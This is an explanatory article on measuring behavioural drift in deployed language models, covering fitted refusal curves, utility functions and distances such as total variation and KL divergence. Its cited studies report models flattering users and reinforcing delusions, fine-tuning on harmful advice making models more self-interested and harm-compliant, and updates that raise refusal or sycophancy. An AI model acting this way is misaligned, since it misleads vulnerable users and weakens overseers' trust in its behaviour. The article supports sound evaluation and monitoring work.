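# Choosing a distance between fitted functions to measure behavioural drift in deployed language models

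## Model behaviour as a function that can change

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or word fragment that could come next. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Deploying a model means opening it to requests, either through a chat application such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other software call the model directly.

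Developers test a model for skill and safety before they deploy it. The results describe the model at the time of the test, but many models change afterwards while keeping the same name. To measure how much a model has changed, an evaluator can treat its behaviour as a mathematical function from inputs to answers, estimate that function at two dates, and compute a distance between the estimates. Many distances would work, but they can give different results for the same pair of estimates.

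### One question, many answers

The weights of today's commercial models usually don't change between releases. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, and the deployed copy learns nothing from its conversations. So two different answers to the same question, an hour apart, are not evidence that the model has changed. Most of the variation comes from random sampling. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how this works in Claude models. The network computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks one at random from a shortlist, which contains just enough of the most likely words to reach a set total probability, typically 99% or 99.9%.

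A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours likely words when it picks the next one. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely word, so the same question should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He gave an open Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. They were identical for the first 102 text fragments (tokens), then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. The completions differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with load. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because the chip rounds as it adds, a different order gives slightly different sums. This occasionally swaps two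 nearly tied words. When He used routines that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions matched.

A single answer is only a sample, so comparisons across dates should use the probabilities of the model's possible answers. The behaviour function $f(y \mid x)$ gives the probability that a model produces answer $y$ to input $x$ under stated settings. If a model refuses a borderline medical question in 30 runs out of 100, $f(\text{refusal} \mid x)$ is roughly 0.3. Nobody can tabulate the probabilities of all possible texts, so evaluators usually sort answers into a few categories first.

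### What changes the function

Drift is a change in the behaviour function relative to a baseline, which is the model version, settings and date against which an evaluator compares later behaviour. Drift can be good in some ways and bad in others. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a proposal for measuring AI systems with the tools of psychology, mentions models that fabricate less but refuse more, and models that become warmer but more sycophantic.

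New weights are the obvious cause of a change in a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to GPT-5 Instant on October 3, 2025, which trained the model to recognise distress, and a change of style to GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026, in both ChatGPT and the API. Both models kept their names. Businesses also fine-tune models, which means training them further on the business's own examples, and the effects can reach well beyond the subject of those examples. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. Training on the harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests unrelated to medicine.

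One of those models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers resembled those of a copy trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, and shifted only at 90%. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. The same weights therefore give at least two behaviour functions, and testing under one setting reveals little about the other.

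Providers adjust such settings often, sometimes by accident. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two of its levels and, unintentionally, at a third, which it restored on February 4. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, on March 4, 2026 and reversed the decision on April 7 after complaints. Changes to the system prompt, the instructions that a provider or business places ahead of the user's message, can also alter behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that capped the length of replies, after several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations, run after users complained, found a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the line four days after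 shipping it.

The software that runs a model can also change its behaviour. In August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, and an unrelated change in load balancing raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. For requests sent in that hour, the behaviour function was a mixture of the intended function (84%) and a degraded one (16%). A separate fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic says its evaluations did not detect the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

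### When the questions change instead

A model's overall statistics can also change because its users ask for different things. Suppose a model refuses 2% of ordinary requests and 90% of requests about weapons. If weapons requests grow from 1% to 5% of traffic, the overall refusal rate rises from 2.9% to 6.4%, even though the model treats each request as before.

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) formalises this distinction by splitting the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ into $P(X)$, how often each input occurs, and $P(Y \mid X)$, how likely each label is for a given input. Either can change without the other. The paper studies changes in the world around a fixed classifier, so its $Y$ is the true label. If $Y$ is instead the model's answer, $P(Y \mid X)$ is the behaviour function, and only a change in that function counts as drift.

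Shifts in $P(X)$ are large in practice. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat, a collection of a million real user queries. They trained models on prompts from one period, user group or region, tested them on prompts from another, and compared them with models trained on data from the test setting. The models trained on data from a different setting lost 73% of these comparisons on average. Such shifts matter to anyone running a service, but they call for a different remedy from drift. To isolate drift, an evaluator gives the model the same inputs at both dates, or reweights the two sets of results to a common mix of inputs.

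### Two measured cases

The best-known early measurement is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered identical questions. On 1,000 questions asking whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's behaviour function had plainly changed, but it is much less clear whether its underlying arithmetic skill had. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite, which by itself puts accuracy close to 50%. It had also stopped writing out its working, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

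Their other tasks show why a difference in scores is a weak measure of drift. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, 27.9% of GPT-3.5's answers changed, but its accuracy fell by only 0.8 points because new mistakes nearly balanced the corrected ones. On opinion-poll questions, which have no correct answers, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues also compared two runs of each version and found disagreement of 2.8% for March and 7.0% for June. A reader needs those two figures to tell how much of the 27% was noise between runs.

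A provider can point an API name at a new model version at any time. OpenAI's documentation says that gpt-5-chat-latest refers to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-5-chat-latest in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model played a user drifting towards delusion or conspiracy theories, and GPT-5 graded the replies. In August 2025, harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, outweighed helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. In early October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar ratio.

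Fourteen conversations is a small sample. The August data also came from the original run of a public benchmark, Spiral-Bench, while Kirgis and colleagues ran the October test themselves, so differences in procedure could in principle have affected the results. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both runs, which should not have happened if the procedure had changed much. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction, because human graders found a ratio of helpful to harmful behaviour of about 2.6 to 1 in the October conversations.

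The likely cause is the update of October 3, though neither party draws the connection. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model before and after that update. The share of acceptable answers rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on a deliberately hard set of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. On extremism it went from 0.933 to 0.925, and accuracy on a set of factual questions went from 0.46 to 0.44. Whether the update counts as a large change or a negligible one therefore depends on the inputs used to measure it.

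### Two meanings of "fitted function"

A fitted function is one whose parameters have been adjusted to match data. A trained language model is a fitted function with billions of parameters, and its behaviour function is what it computes under given settings. An evaluator can also fit a much smaller function to the model's answers. For example, they might rate a few hundred requests for harmfulness, record how often the model refuses each, and fit a smooth curve of refusal probability against harmfulness. That curve has perhaps two parameters, the harmfulness at which refusal reaches 50% and the steepness of the rise. Another example is a utility function fitted to a model's choices between pairs of outcomes.

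"Behaviour function" already refers to what the network computes, so "fitted function" is best kept for the estimate that an evaluator builds from the model's answers. Sampling noise or a poor fit can change this estimate even when the model has not changed. The estimate can also miss a real change, since a two-parameter curve can stay the same while the model changes in a way the curve cannot express.

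### The general form of a distance

Nearly every measure of drift has two parts. A distance $d$ compares the two sets of answer probabilities at a single input, and a rule combines the results over an input distribution $\mu$, which assigns each input a weight. With averaging as the rule, the distance between a baseline $f$ and a later function $g$ is

$$D(f,g) = \sum_x \mu(x)\, d\big(f(\cdot \mid x),\, g(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

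Suppose refusals stay at 1% on everyday questions but rise from 20% to 60% on questions about drug doses, and let $d$ be the change in refusal probability. If everyday questions carry 95% of the weight and dose questions 5%, the average distance is 0.02 and the largest is 0.40. If dose questions carry half the weight, the average distance between the same two models is 0.20.

For $D$ to behave like a distance on a map it must satisfy the axioms of a metric:

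- $D(f,g)$ is never negative.
- $D(f,g) = 0$ exactly when $f$ and $g$ are identical.
- $D(f,g) = D(g,f)$, which is symmetry.
- $D(f,h) \le D(f,g) + D(g,h)$, the triangle inequality: a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions, and it is a metric. If a model refuses a question 50% of the time at the baseline, 30% after one update and 10% after a second, the total variation is 0.2 between the model before and after each update, and 0.4 between the baseline and the model after the second update.

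A pseudometric relaxes the second axiom, so that two different functions may be at distance zero. The difference in overall refusal rate is a pseudometric. If one model refuses every chemistry question and no legal questions, and another does the reverse, both refuse 50% of a test split equally between the two subjects, so the distance between them is zero. This is a flaw if the evaluator cares which questions each model refuses, and a convenience otherwise. Strictly speaking, even an average of total variation is only a pseudometric on behaviour functions, because two models that differ only on inputs with zero weight are at distance zero.

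A divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, but it need not be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality. The usual example is KL divergence, the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities. In the refusal example, going from 50% to 10% gives a KL divergence of 0.51 when averaged under the baseline and 0.37 when averaged under the later version. The two separate updates give 0.09 and 0.15, which add up to less than half of 0.51. A team that approved each update by its KL divergence could therefore end up much further from the baseline than the sum of the steps. Webb and colleagues thought a metric desirable for this sort of reason, since drift often passes through several intermediate states, and used one, the Hellinger distance, in their case study. The triangle inequality matters little to someone who always measures directly from the baseline.

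### Why not compare the weights?

With access to both versions of a model, one could subtract one set of weights from the other instead of comparing their answers to questions. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) gave an early explanation of why this works badly in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*. They trained a small image classifier from three random starting points and tracked both its weights and its outputs on a fixed batch of images. The three sets of weights began far apart and moved further apart. The outputs began almost together and followed nearly the same path through early training, then separated. For most of training, the distance the weights moved from one pass through the data to the next was negatively correlated with the change in outputs.

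The distance between two models' weights is an unreliable measure of behavioural change, partly because swapping two units inside a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. In deployed language models, a new system prompt, a shorter reasoning budget or a routing fault leaves the weights unchanged, so the weight distance is zero however much the answers change. Outside evaluators also cannot see the weights of closed models. Weight change can still be informative for narrower purposes, such as predicting what a fine-tuned network will forget.

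Benjamin and colleagues also found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the distance between outputs to within a few percent. But their networks gave the full list of class probabilities for each image in a single run. An evaluator who sees only a language model's written answers has to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, which takes more runs and adds noise.

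### The steps of the job

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has suggested drift bounds for future models that learn while in use. Such a model would have to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, and exceeding that distance would trigger a new evaluation. The Initiative presents this as an idea still to be developed, and most of the steps are the same for models that change through ordinary updates. The evaluator decides which inputs, settings and answers to compare, then chooses a distance measure that suits the decision at stake. The evaluator then calibrates the measure on the system itself. Kaplan does this by comparing a model with itself, to find how large a distance noise alone produces, and by inducing drift of known strength, to see how the measured distance responds. Someone can then use these results to set a bound and test the model against it, but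 has to keep checking that the bound still means what it did when it was set.

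## Deciding what to compare: inputs, settings and the function to fit

Before computing a distance, an evaluator must choose which inputs to send, which settings to use and which aspect of the answers to fit. These choices limit the kinds of drift any distance can detect.

### Inputs

Recorded traffic is a sample of real user requests, so an average over it estimates the change that typical users will see. It is less useful for measuring changes on rare requests. If one request in 10,000 asks about a dangerous drug dose, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. The evaluator also has to freeze the sample and send it to both versions. In recorded conversations, every user message after the first responds to something the baseline model wrote, so a later version has to continue from replies it might never have given.

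A fixed test set lets the evaluator choose the subjects and the difficulty, but a badly chosen set can hide a change. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models yes-or-no questions about the same 18 moral dilemmas and measured how much the form of the question moved the answers. The form had a large effect where a model was nearly undecided and little effect where it leaned strongly to one side. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash both showed small average effects. GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so its small average is evidence that the form of the question had little influence on it. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and according to the fitted curves, its small average comes from two large effects in opposite directions. Similarly, a refusal test that contains only obviously harmless and obviously dangerous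 requests will show almost no drift, even if the model now treats everything in between differently.

For rare, high-stakes situations, evaluators usually have to write the inputs themselves. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages, one per day, from a user who starts out stressed and short of sleep and ends up convinced that he and the AI are allies against a conspiracy. They sent the same messages to 15 models, and four trained psychology students rated each reply on a scale from 1 (takes the user's claims at face value) to 4 (consistently treats them as signs of a mental health problem). Claude Haiku 4.5 first described the situation in clinical terms on day 3 and four other models never did, a difference that no single message would have shown.

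The script gives every model the same inputs, but the simulated user never reacts to the replies. Kirgis and colleagues had another model play the user. This is more realistic, but later messages then depend on earlier replies, so two versions no longer receive identical inputs. Neither design measures how often such conversations happen, so an evaluator who cares about both typical users and rare disasters needs at least two input sets.

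### Settings

The evaluator should record everything that could affect an answer: the exact model version and date, the system prompt, the temperature, the reasoning effort, the length limit, the available tools, the conversation so far, the wording of the question, and the judge that sorts the answers. Any difference in these between the two dates adds to the measured distance.

A request for low reasoning effort does not guarantee any reasoning. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% and 99.1% of calls, and GPT-5.6 Luna used none on 60.5%. The evaluator should therefore log the reasoning the model actually did, especially since drift can be visible with reasoning off and hidden with it on. The software that sends the request can also add text to it. Even in its most minimal configuration, Claude's command-line client added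 505 characters to each request, and OpenAI's Codex client added about 1,072 tokens of tool descriptions. An update to the client can therefore change the input even when the evaluator's prompt stays the same.

The form of a question can affect a model's answers more than most updates do. With reasoning off and "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed breaking a moral rule for the greater good 91 percentage points less often when "yes" meant endorsing it than when "no" did. The number of items in a prompt also affects the answers. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each sum in a separate prompt, a tenfold increase in the sum multiplied the fitted rating by only about 1.5. When they rated all the sums in one list, the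 same increase multiplied it by 7 to 10. An evaluator who switched from separate prompts to a list between two dates would record a large drift in an unchanged model.

Holding a setting fixed removes it as a source of difference, but the result then applies only to the value chosen. If users run a model both with and without reasoning, the evaluator should measure both. But nobody cares about the answer under one particular order of the options, so it makes sense to ask the question in both orders and average the results.

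The evaluator also needs a rule for missing answers. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the delusion conversation at the last message instead of replying. In Huang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every question about two veterinary dilemmas, while GPT-5.6 Luna answered them all. Dropping such cases would hide a change from answering to refusing, which may be the most important change.

### Next-token probabilities

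The probability of each possible next token is the most direct thing to compare. Anyone running an open model can read these probabilities from a single run, and some APIs report at least the largest of them. If the question demands "yes" or "no", the probability of the "yes" token is very nearly the behaviour function. Huang checked this on two open models by comparing token probabilities with the frequencies of sampled answers. On the log-odds scale, where a perfect match has a slope of 1, the slopes were 1.00 for a Nemotron model and 1.11 for a Qwen model.

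For longer answers, the evaluator can give both versions the same text and compare their probabilities at every position. This takes little compute and detects small changes, but it counts changes in style as well as substance. If a model used to open its refusals with "I can't" and now opens them with "Sorry", its probabilities have shifted a lot even though it refuses the same requests. In reasoning models, the probability of the final answer also depends on the reasoning before it, which varies from run to run, so a measurement from a single run doesn't give the answer's overall probability.

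### Categories and scores

An evaluator who can see only text, or who cares only about its meaning, can have a judge sort repeated answers to the same question into categories. If a category has true probability $p$, its observed share over $n$ independent runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For example, a 30% refusal rate measured over 100 runs has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points.

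This works only if the judge applies the categories consistently. Huang let models answer the dilemmas in free text and had judges from two model families record which course of action the model chose in each answer. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and all 159 disagreements were over whether the model had committed to a choice.

Sterna and colleagues had more trouble with their category for replies that advised the user to stop the conversation and seek help. Their raters' agreement was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They replaced the category with two narrower ones, advice to see a professional and advice to step away from the chatbot. A second coder then matched the first on 84% and 95% of a subsample. With a category as loose as the original, a change of rater could easily be mistaken for a change in the model.

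### A response curve

Categories give a separate estimate for every input. A response curve ties the estimates together by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly along some scale. The running example from here on is a model that receives requests graded from 0 to 10 for risk. Its probability of refusing a request of grade $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-m)}}.$$

This is a logistic curve. The midpoint $m$ is the grade at which the model refuses half the time, and the slope $k$ controls how sharply the refusal rate rises around it. At the baseline $m = 5$ and $k = 1$, so the model refuses 5% of requests at grade 2, 27% at grade 4, 73% at grade 6 and 95% at grade 8. The requests have to be graded once with a fixed rubric and the same grades used at both dates, because a change in grading would shift the curve.

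To see how the fit works, take the logarithm of the odds of refusal:

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = k(x-m).$$

This is a straight line in $x$. Suppose the evaluator sends 100 requests at each grade, and the model refuses 27 at grade 4 and 73 at grade 6. The log-odds of refusal are −0.99 and +0.99. The line rises by 1.99 over two grades, so its slope is about 1, and it crosses zero halfway between them, so the midpoint is 5.

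Drawing a line through log-odds fails when the model refuses none of the requests at some grade, because the log-odds are then infinite. Evaluators therefore use maximum likelihood, which works directly on the individual answers. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model refused request $i$ and 0 if it complied. The computer searches for the $m$ and $k$ that make the observed answers most probable, which means maximising

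$$\sum_i \Big[\,y_i \ln p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\ln\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

With 20 different requests at each of the 11 grades, the 95% interval is about ±0.44 for the midpoint and ±0.26 for the slope. With 100 at each grade, the intervals shrink to ±0.20 and ±0.11. Grades 4 to 6 supply about two-thirds of the information about the midpoint, because at the extremes the model nearly always gives the same answer. If all 220 requests in the smaller sample came from grades 0 to 2, as they might in ordinary traffic, the interval for the midpoint would be roughly ±4.6, which covers almost the entire scale. Whether the curve is worth fitting can therefore depend on the choice of inputs.

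### A utility function

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted such functions to the choices of 23 language models among 500 outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and combined the counts to estimate $P(x \succ y)$, the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$.

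They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random quantity that varies a little each time the question comes up. For each outcome $o$, the utility follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$. The model chooses $x$ over $y$ whenever the utility drawn for $x$ is the larger. If the two draws are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean $\mu(x)-\mu(y)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$. The chance that the difference is positive depends only on how many standard deviations its mean lies above zero:

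$$z = \frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}, \qquad P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $z$. If the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, $z$ is 0.8 and the model should choose $x$ 79% of the time. We fit the function by adjusting all the means and variances until these predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

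Adding the same number to every mean in a fitted utility function leaves its predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. The evaluator therefore has to fix a zero point and a unit before comparing two fitted utility functions, which is part of choosing a distance between them.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, more than is practical to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted the model. They then added pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, refitted, and repeated. This is efficient for a single measurement, but repeating the procedure at each date to measure drift would produce different pairs, so recording the baseline's pairs and asking about the same ones again is safer.

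Invalid answers also need care. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, counted each unusable response as half a vote for each option. This does little harm when such responses are rare, but if a later version of the model often declined to choose, the rule would make its refusals look like indifference between the outcomes.

### Checking the fit

Software will return a midpoint or a utility for almost any data, so the evaluator has to check that the result is meaningful. One check is how precisely the data determine the parameters. Sterna and colleagues fitted logistic curves to their ratings, using the day of the conversation as the input instead of risk and adding a parameter for the level at which the curve flattens out. The midpoint is the day on which a model is halfway to that level. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the ratings that the curve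 accounts for.

| Model | Midpoint (day) | 95% interval | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 | 0.996 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.8 | 2.4–22.9 | 0.930 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 21.1 | 1.5–23.0 | 0.815 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 24.9 | 2.8–27.8 | 0.069 |

Of these four midpoints, only Claude Haiku 4.5's is precise enough to compare across dates. The curve for GPT-5.1 Thinking fits the ratings closely, but its midpoint could lie almost anywhere in a three-week range, so a high $R^2$ does not guarantee a precise midpoint. Claude Opus 3 went back and forth between naive and clinical replies, which no rising curve can describe. The intervals are also too narrow, because Sterna and colleagues obtained them by resampling the four raters, which captures disagreement between raters but not variation between conversations with the same model.

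Parameters can be estimated precisely even when the fitted function has the wrong shape, so another check is whether the fit predicts answers that were not used to produce it. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for seven models in four subject areas, holding back 5% of the pairs each time. The fitted utilities predicted the choice in the held-back pairs with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and 0.889 in the worst of the 28 cases. Saving more members of the same group also almost always had the higher utility, as common sense suggests. But accuracy depends only on which option the model favours. If a later version chose an outcome 60% of the time instead of 95%, accuracy on that pair would not change. To measure drift, the evaluator should also compare predicted and observed probabilities.

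New inputs are a harder test than held-back pairs. Huang used curves fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to predict how the question's form would affect its answers to ten new dilemmas, and sealed the predictions before looking at those answers. The predicted average effect of the answer word was −0.44, and the observed effect was −0.49. For the order of the options, the predicted effect was −0.37 and the observed effect was −0.32. But across individual dilemmas, predictions and observations correlated at only 0.20 for the answer word and 0.39 for the order, and the averages were accurate partly because errors cancelled. Curves this accurate could support a claim about average drift, but an evaluator could not use them to identify which inputs had changed.

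Asking for the same information in a different way is harder still. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If the person would pay \$300 for one flight and \$350 for a second, and both cost \$320, the price of the second should have to rise by \$50 to make the person indifferent. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times, averaged the answers, and looked for the single set of dollar values that came closest to all the averages.

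For all six models, the hypothesis that one utility function fits the answers was rejected. The typical remaining error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments but 19–45% for hotels, although the hotel questions had a different structure. The two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 42–88% of comparisons, depending on the model. Repeating the questions more often would reduce random noise but not the disagreement between question types.

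This is consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's high accuracy, because they used one type of question and predicted only which option a model would choose, whereas Ford and colleagues required dollar amounts to agree across two types. Ford and colleagues' test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at any price, which could explain some of the misfit. The practical lesson is to fit a separate function for each type of question and never to switch types between dates.

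A utility function that fits well may not predict a model's other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won, with the outcome taken from either the top or bottom third of the model's ranking. Blind judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The judges could detect real differences, because work from models urged to do their best won 76.8% of comparisons. The tests did not cover the largest models of the time, but for these seven, a change in fitted preferences would not have been evidence that the quality of their work had changed.

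### When the fit is poor

A poor fit can create apparent drift. If two groups of raters scored the same GPT-5.1 Thinking transcripts, the midpoints fitted to their scores could differ by weeks. Fitting the wrong shape of curve can have a similar effect when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the model in the running example refuses an extra 5% of all requests, regardless of risk. The logistic curve has to approach zero at low risk, so the fitted slope is flatter. The more low-risk requests the test contains, the flatter the slope becomes, so a second test with more of them would show a fall in $k$ even though the model had not changed.

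A poor fit can also hide real drift. Suppose half the requests concern chemistry and half concern law, and the refusal curves for both have a midpoint of 5 at the baseline. After an update, the midpoint falls to 4 for chemistry and rises to 6 for law. At grade 5, refusals rise from 50% to 73% for chemistry and fall to 27% for law. A single curve fitted to all requests still has its midpoint at 5, and the combined refusal rate moves by at most about 4 percentage points at any grade.

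A richer curve solves both problems. In the chemistry and law example, the evaluator can fit a separate curve for each subject. In the other, an extra parameter can let the curve level off above zero:

$$p(x) = a + \frac{1-a}{1+e^{-k(x-m)}},$$

where $a$ is the refusal rate that remains at the lowest risk. Each added parameter needs more data, and a parameter that the data cannot pin down brings back the wide intervals. Huang handles doubtful fits by flagging them, for example when an estimate runs into the edge of the range the computer may search, and uses the worst of them only for the direction of an effect and never for its size.

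If no curve fits, the evaluator can compare the refusal rates at each of the 11 grades directly. This makes no assumption about shape, but it takes more data than fitting a two-parameter curve, since with 100 requests per grade, each rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The evaluator can also use simple milestones. Sterna and colleagues recorded the first day on which each model used clinical terms and the first day on which it did so consistently, with "never" as a possible result. These milestones covered Claude Opus 3 and the four models whose ratings never rose, none of which the logistic curve fit.

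## Distances between distributions of answers

For each question, the evaluator has a baseline probability $p(y)$ and a later probability $q(y)$ for every answer $y$. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten of the many ways to measure the difference between $p$ and $q$, along with the inequalities that connect them.

A small example makes the main distances easy to compare. A model that receives a borderline question can comply, hedge or refuse. The table gives the probability of each response at baseline and in three possible cases after an update.

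| | Comply | Hedge | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| More refusals | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| More hedging | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| No refusals | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 |

### Total variation

In symbols, total variation (TV) is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|.$$

For the update with more refusals, this is (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03)/2 = 0.05. We divide by two because the sum counts moved probability twice, once for the answers that lose it and once for the answers that gain it. TV is therefore the amount of probability that has moved. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

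Price, Tian and colleagues also explain TV as a guessing game in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026). Someone reads a single answer, which is equally likely to come from either version, and guesses which version wrote it. The best possible guesser is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, or 52.5% in the example.

TV also limits how far any average can move. Let $h(y)$ be any score between 0 and 1. Then

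$$\sum_y h(y)p(y)-\sum_y h(y)q(y)=\sum_y h(y)\,[p(y)-q(y)]$$

$$\le \sum_{y:\,p(y)>q(y)}[p(y)-q(y)]=\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

The inequality holds because removing the negative terms and setting $h$ to 1 in the others cannot decrease the sum. Swapping $p$ and $q$ proves the same limit for a change in the other direction. The probability of an event is the mean of $h$ when $h$ is 1 for the answers in the event and 0 for the rest. So a TV of 0.05 guarantees that the rate of refusals, or of any other kind of answer, has moved by at most 5 percentage points, which makes TV convenient when a decision depends on a rate. If compliance scores 0, hedging 0.5 and refusal 1, the mean score rises from 0.06 to 0.10, which is within the limit.

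TV measures absolute changes in probability, so a rise in refusals from 2% to 5% contributes as much as a rise from 50% to 53%, even though the first rise makes refusals two and a half times as frequent.

### KL divergence

KL divergence works with ratios. The forward version averages the log ratio under the baseline:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

For the update with more refusals, the three terms are

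$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.85}+0.08\ln\frac{0.08}{0.10}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.05}=0.05144-0.01785-0.01833,$$

which comes to 0.0153 nats. A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. One can read the result as evidence: an answer drawn from the baseline favours the baseline over the later version by 0.0153 nats on average. The reverse version, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages under the later distribution and gives 0.0195. It is larger because refusals changed most in proportion, and they carry more weight in the later distribution.

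KL ranges from 0 to infinity, and a small change can make it infinite. If refusals vanish, the forward version includes the term $0.02\ln(0.02/0)$, which is infinite even though only 2% of the probability has moved (TV is 0.02). The reverse version is 0.0202, but it would be infinite if the update introduced an answer that the baseline never gave.

This is a practical problem for anyone who estimates probabilities from samples. A category with a true probability of 2% is missing from 13% of samples of 100 answers, so an unchanged model can appear to be infinitely far from itself. People usually replace the zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. In the example without refusals, setting the refusal probability to 0.001 and subtracting the same amount from the compliance probability gives a forward KL of 0.041, while using 0.0001 gives 0.086. Price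 and colleagues object to such smoothing because someone has to choose the amount, and no choice guarantees a good approximation in every case.

Pinsker's inequality connects the two distances:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

For the update with more refusals, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.0153/2}=0.087$, above the true TV of 0.05. The inequality guarantees that TV is small whenever KL is small. Above 2 nats it is useless, because the right-hand side exceeds 1 and TV never does. The converse does not hold in general, as the example of the vanished refusals shows.

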